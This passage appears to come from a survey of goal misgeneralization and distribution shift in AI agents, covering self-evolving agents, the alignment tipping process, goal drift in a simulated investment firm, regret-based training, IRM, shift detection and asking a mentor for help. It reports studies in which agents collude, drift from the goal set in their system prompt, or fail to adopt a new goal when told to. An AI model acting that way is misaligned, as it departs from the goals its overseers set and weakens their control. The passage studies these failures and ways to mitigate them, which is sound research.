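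After each block, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on separate examples of every kind of task in the stream. They measured learning as the gain on a kind of task at the end of its own block. They measured instability as the sum of two losses: the average drop below the starting score before that block, and any fall from the end of that block to the end of the stream. The table gives all results in percentage points.

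| Method | Final gain, topic | Final gain, workflow | Final gain, domain | Final gain, compound | Average learning | Average instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | −1.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | −1.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Self-evolution helped overall, except when the topic changed. GEPA learned the most but was the least stable. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between learning and stability, although ReasoningBank did better than Meta-Harness on both averages. Most test sets had 50 tasks, so a two-point difference is a single task, and small differences between methods mean little.

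The largest losses occurred when similar requests needed opposite responses. In workflow drift, GEPA learned to ask for missing information in 29.8% of the relevant cases, and its accuracy on them rose by 15.5 points. GEPA then received 50 complete requests, which rewarded immediate action and gave no evidence about what to do when information was missing. After it rewrote its instructions to fit these requests, it asked in only 11.2% of the earlier cases, and the accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points.

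Separate notes did not solve this problem. Requests in the two workflow blocks used the same functions and almost the same language, so ReasoningBank could not use similarity to select the note that applied. At the end of the stream, for 52% of requests with missing information, it retrieved a note from the block where asking was wrong. Its gain on requests with missing information fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

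Some agents kept what they had learned earlier. When GEPA moved from science experiments to unrelated tasks, it added new instructions and kept the old ones word for word. Its performance on science tasks improved slightly. ReasoningBank also showed no forgetting on the same sequence of tasks. In workflow drift, Meta-Harness retained everything it had learned about missing information, but it rejected many later changes and ended two points below its starting score on complete requests.

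Agents can also forget when tasks are mixed rather than presented in blocks. When Chen and colleagues mixed all four kinds of task in the compound stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the different tasks still had to share limited space in one prompt. Meta-Harness's gain rose from 0.8 to 1.9. These streams come from existing benchmarks and measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a deployed agent would forget a safety rule in the same way.

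### The alignment tipping process

A history of rewards can also shift an agent's choices even when its instructions stay the same. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for a change from behaviour learned in training to behaviour that immediate feedback rewards. In their tests, they added a record of earlier decisions and outcomes to each new prompt but did not change the model's weights.

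In one test, an agent could solve a mathematics problem directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on a simple problem only if it raised the chance of success by about 42 percentage points, but on a hard one 10 points were enough. Experience with simple problems gives an agent good reason to avoid the tool on similar problems, but not on hard ones.

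Han and colleagues gave the agents up to five simple problems, then tested them on hard ones:

| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, five simple problems | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, five simple problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
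| Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for tool use | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Tool use fell in every model, and training that encouraged it did not prevent the decline. But this decline alone cannot explain the lower accuracy. When the number of simple problems rose from one to four, the last model's tool use fell from 41.4% to 22.3%, while its accuracy was 52.2% in both cases. Choosing the easier method too often is a mild failure, so calling it a loss of alignment may exaggerate its seriousness.

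In a second test, eight agents decided whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if not. Agents that did not collude kept their capital. An agent should therefore expect to gain from colluding if it thinks the chance of success is above one half, and the result of the first round can change that estimate. In one run that needed four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

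Training against collusion reduced its initial rate at this threshold from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate rose again in later rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same feedback process can therefore also restore the intended behaviour.

The effects of training lasted better in a bargaining game, where each of eight agents had to push a shared value up or down according to its role. Over six rounds, the untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their roles or left the value unchanged. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on examples of keeping to its role continued to make few such proposals. This result is an exception to Han and colleagues' general conclusion that current training methods provide limited protection.

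### Goal drift within one context

Even without stored memory, an agent's behaviour can change during a long task, because the text in its context grows with every step. This drift does not change the weights, and it ends when someone clears the context, unless the agent has saved the text or passed it to another agent.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then favoured the other goal without directly ordering the agent to adopt it. The main drift score was the share of the budget that went into stocks that suited the assigned goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. For example, shares of 80% without pressure and 60% with it gave a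 drift of 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. For the emissions goal they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, so the models did not drift only towards one preferred goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt said that the assigned goal was the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other. Some apparent drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to an unclear instruction, since a portfolio manager might expect to consider complaints from the firm's stakeholders. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

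In other runs, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal, then return to its main one. Longer phases on the opposite goal led to more drift afterwards. Arike and colleagues attribute much of this drift to pattern-matching, meaning that the agent continues the kind of behaviour already in its context.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test of direct pressure on newer models with an even more explicit prompt. They found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then let other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, usually continued its behaviour and drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

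An agent can also know its goal and still fail to undo earlier actions. When models took over after a long temporary phase, most put new money into the correct stocks but kept the unsuitable ones, although the prompt explicitly required selling them. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

A model's own past behaviour can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, whereas the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude generally switched. Resistance to change is therefore not always desirable, since the models in this test should have adopted the new goal.

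Obedience to the system prompt did not reliably predict which models would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the prompt, the two GPT-5 models always followed the prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it tended to inherit drift. Gemini-2.5-Flash and the standard Claude model usually followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests. The effect of an inherited context also varied between the investment firm and a simulated emergency room, so a model's stability in one is weak evidence that it will be stable in the other.

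## Ways to expose or limit unintended behaviour before a shift

Developers usually need more information than ordinary training provides to expose unintended behaviour before a shift. They can get this information from rare situations in training, unlabelled examples of the new conditions, a comparison of several environments, or an expert who steps in when something looks unfamiliar.

### Training on the situations that separate two goals

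If a proxy goal fails in a few training situations, developers can try to find those situations and train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) works out when ordinary training is too weak without this step. The paper considers an environment with many possible configurations, called levels. In one example, a mouse should reach the cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

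A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy has a return (total discounted reward) for the intended goal more than C below the best possible. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Suppose a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, this share rises to β after the shift, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

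Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise the average return over the training levels, but in practice stops slightly short of the maximum. Let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy within ε of the best average return in training that is optimal for the proxy after the shift and falls more than β·C short of the best return for the intended goal.

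The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy, even at the expense of the intended goal. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. After the shift, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 afterwards. The theorem shows that training may return such a policy, but whether it does depends on inductive bias.

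The alternative is to minimise the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and its own, on whichever levels make that gap largest. One can imagine an adversary that responds to the agent's policy π by choosing the distribution of levels Λ with the greatest regret G(π; Λ). Training then looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Under the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of the best return for the intended goal after the shift, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it then has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one after the shift. A mouse that ignores the cheese is not within ε of the minimum, because the adversary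 can move the cheese. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every distribution is within ε of the minimum.

An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret would be less useful. It could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would have nothing to learn from the level, because every policy would earn zero return and have zero regret.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot observe everything. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent has a single try. Whatever it does, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. It could then lose up to 0.5 on an unrelated, fully visible level without raising its worst-case regret, so correcting that loss would not improve the minimax objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined objective that goes on to reduce regret elsewhere could address this.

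Developers do not need to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to generate training levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, for example in a simulator, and reward the agent correctly in those levels. If the reward were wrong in these rare levels, the adversary would concentrate training on the mistake.

### Results in mazes, and the problem of estimating regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The proxy was the corner in the first and a dish that usually held the cheese in the second. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game in which chests become scarce after the shift. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

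The usual method was domain randomisation, which samples training levels from a fixed distribution. One regret-based method, PLR⊥, stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels.

Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, 2% had been enough. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and with some methods they did so at lower shares. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was very robust in all three mazes at every share above zero.

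ACCEL could prevent the failure even when training started with no distinguishing levels, as long as the edits could create them. If they could not, the adversary had no such levels to find. The method's success thus depends on how widely the adversary can search, as well as on the objective.

Regret-based training also depends on how regret is estimated, because developers seldom know the best possible return and so can't calculate regret exactly. The practical estimate in these experiments used the highest return the agent had earned on a level. In the mazes with keys and chests, where chests were scarce, an agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

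The same difficulty affects other ways of choosing levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which is p·(1 − p) for an agent that succeeds with probability p. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and zero for a mouse that always runs to the corner and never reaches the cheese. An estimate based on the highest return so far would also be zero for that mouse if it had never found the cheese on that level. Selecting levels by either measure can therefore miss those where a proxy fails completely.

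Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate of regret that works even if no attempt succeeds when the level is scored. It compares the agent's average return with the highest return it could expect from any position it passed through. Suppose its average return on a level is 0.2, but it once reached a position from which it could expect 0.9, then moved away. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.7 if the environment is deterministic and the expectation is correct. Mead and colleagues report that this estimate outperformed the existing ones in mazes where a few levels require a key, and that its advantage grew with the size of the maze when they combined it with a program that builds each maze while the agent explores it.

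The experiments measured whether agents could solve new mazes, not which of two goals the agents had learned. The method scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, because an overestimated value could make an impossible level look instructive. It also relies on learned value estimates, which can reflect the same proxy as the policy. For example, the CoinRun critic would have estimated no loss of value when the agent ran past a coin.

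### Learning several rules and choosing later

When all the labelled data fit two rules, developers can train a model of each and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a network that has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. They train every head to fit the labelled data, and train the heads to give different answers to unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Someone then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right.

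In one illustration, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head of the model might learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is then enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new photographs, an animal classifier and a background classifier agree half the time and have a mutual information of zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would rely on the same features. Two such heads would never agree, but an animal classifier and its opposite would have the maximum mutual information of one bit on these photographs.

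The penalty is less suitable when the old pattern still holds in most of the new data. If only one new photograph in ten showed an animal on the wrong background, the two correct classifiers would agree 90% of the time and share about 0.53 bits of information. Training would then push the heads away from the pair the developers want.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested their method on distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds, using training photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst, their method was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary models. With four labels from the new conditions, it did better than two other methods with 128. On tumour images from a hospital absent from training, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other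 methods that also used unlabelled images.

The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of portraits. Lee and colleagues' method reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, whether developers tuned it with labels for every group or with average accuracy alone. A competing method reached 81.1% with the group labels but only 40.6% without them. The main advantage of Lee and colleagues' method is therefore that it needs less information about which groups are at risk.

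This method still needs examples of the new conditions. In the steering problem, one head could learn to follow the lane and the other to follow the car ahead, but only if the unlabelled recordings included forks. Developers who expect forks can collect such recordings, but they cannot collect examples of a change they have not foreseen.

### Rules that hold across environments

Another approach is to look for relations that stay the same across several training environments, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the formal definition. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. The combined predictor is invariant if the same w has the lowest possible error for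 those features in every environment. Among such predictors, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total error on the training environments.

Suppose two regions each supply equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The animal's shape then matches the label 75% of the time in both regions. The background matches it 90% of the time in the first region and 70% in the second. A classifier that uses only the background should give "cow" a probability of 0.9 for grass in the first region but 0.7 in the second, so no single background classifier is best in both. For shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both regions. IRM would reject the background, although on average the background matches the label more often than shape does.

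This works only if the training environments differ in the right way. If the background matched the label 90% of the time in both regions, it would pass the test as well. Two regions may also be too few when there are several shortcuts. Suppose lighting matches the label 70% of the time in the first region and 90% in the second, independently of the background for each label. When background and lighting both indicate a cow, the odds of a cow are

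(0.9·0.7)/(0.1·0.3) = 21 to 1

in both regions. A feature that counts how many of the two shortcuts indicate a cow also gives even odds in both regions when the shortcuts conflict. The count is therefore invariant, although it contains nothing about the animal. A third region where both shortcuts matched 90% of the time would expose it, because the odds there would be 81 to 1.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) was one of the early criticisms of IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version of the method, which simplifies the classifier to a linear one, can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

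*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows another way to fail. The table gives the paper's measurements of average loss on two versions of a task with coloured digits. The oracle is a reference model, and MRI is a related method the paper proposes.

| Method | First version, training | First version, test | Second version, training | Second version, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
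| IRM, first solver | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRM, second solver | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI, second solver | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that always gives two possible answers equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. IRM with the first solver therefore performed no better than a model that ignored the image, which would be perfectly invariant but useless for prediction. The second solver improved on ordinary training in both tests, but on the first version it only matched the 0.69 loss.

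Two of the four people who proposed IRM later questioned the wider field. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, with three ways of selecting the final model. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the combined data achieved state-of-the-art results on all seven. They argue that an algorithm of this kind is incomplete unless its designers specify how to select a model. In the cow and camel example, a developer who chose between models by their accuracy on held-out photographs from the two regions would again select one that relies on the background.

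### Detecting a shift

Developers who cannot prevent a failure may at least want an alarm when conditions change. A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones. It measures a difference between them, such as the gap between their averages, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large. One way to estimate this is to mix the batches, divide them at random a thousand times and measure the gap each time. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions give a gap as large as the real one, the test detects a shift at the 5% level.

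Two-sample tests, which check whether old and new inputs differ in distribution, do not work well on raw images because images contain too many pixels. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several ways to summarise each input before testing. Across the shifts they studied, the most successful approach applied the tests to the outputs of an already trained classifier. They also found that a model trained to tell old inputs from new ones can help people see what has changed and judge whether the change is harmful.

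That judgement is necessary because the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect. In the steering model, for example, one agent has the intended weights (1, 0), and another has learned to follow the car ahead, with weights (0, 1).

| Change | Difference in inputs | Lane-following agent | Car-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bends become ten times as sharp, and the car ahead keeps to the lane | Very large | Correct | Correct |
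| The car ahead takes the other branch 1% of the time | Very small | Correct | Turns the wrong way at every fork |

A test would detect the first change almost at once, although neither agent makes a mistake. In the second case, suppose left and right bends are equally common and forks bend as sharply as other roads. Each input then has the same distribution as before, so testing each input separately would never reveal the forks, however much data was used. The correlation between the inputs falls only from 1 to 0.98. A test on both inputs jointly could detect the change, but a batch of 100 moments has only a 63% chance of containing a fork. Even if it detected the change, the test would raise the same alarm for both agents, because it doesn't measure what they do.

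An input test also cannot detect concept shift among familiar inputs, which only labels or results can reveal.

Uncertainty signals depend on the agent. The simplest are a low probability for the agent's preferred action, or probabilities spread evenly over many actions. But an agent with a proxy goal may be quite certain about what to do. Disagreement between several models is another signal, though models with the same bias may all agree on the wrong answer. For example, steering agents that all start at (0, 0) all drive between the branches at the fork. Lee and colleagues found something similar in a small classification problem, where independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the available features.

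To test behaviour, developers have to change the situation and observe what the agent does. The stress tests did this on models with different random seeds, and probing does it for an adaptive controller. Developers could use Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history to choose which situations to try first.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation could hand control to someone who knows what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent trained with the coin in its usual place, then played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. Whenever the agent asked for help, an expert agent trained with coins in random places could choose the action.

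The researchers first let the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. With all five versions of this rule, the agent collected more coins than an agent without help, even when requests were rare. But it seldom asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It usually asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

They then used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region containing the training observations and flags whatever falls outside it. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty rules when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin occupies so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. An agent that asked for help at random moments clearly outperformed the uncertainty rules and roughly equalled the anomaly detector, probably because some of its requests came early in the level,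 before it had missed the coin.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. The first received the raw image and triggered requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation and triggered requests 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both did far better than the earlier rules, but the second seems to have found a strategy that didn't involve the coin. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation did not include the coin. An alarm that depends on an agent's representation cannot respond to features missing from that representation.

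*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests were again hard to beat. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

A developer must also decide how readily the agent should ask the expert for help, without having seen the expert or the new conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulate this situation by training a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and letting the fully trained agent act as its expert. Methods tuned this way gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will perform after the shift, and the researchers left out environments where they could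 not build a suitable weak agent. In ten environments, a program trained with access to the real expert and the new conditions found much better times to ask, so a threshold on a single score is probably too simple a rule.

Asking for help matters most when the agent cannot undo its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice. The paper's agent may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent also assumes that what it learns in one state applies to similar states, though less reliably the less similar they are.

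Under these and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's total regret relative to the mentor and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the time T. The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, and it asks questions less and less often, even though some errors are permanent and it may never see the same state twice.

However, progress can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on total regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so halving the guaranteed average regret takes 2^(2n + 2) times as long, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about 4 million times for n = 10. The theorem also requires a suitable measure of similarity. In CoinRun, a screen with a misplaced coin would have to count as very different from the training screens, even though only a few pixels have changed.
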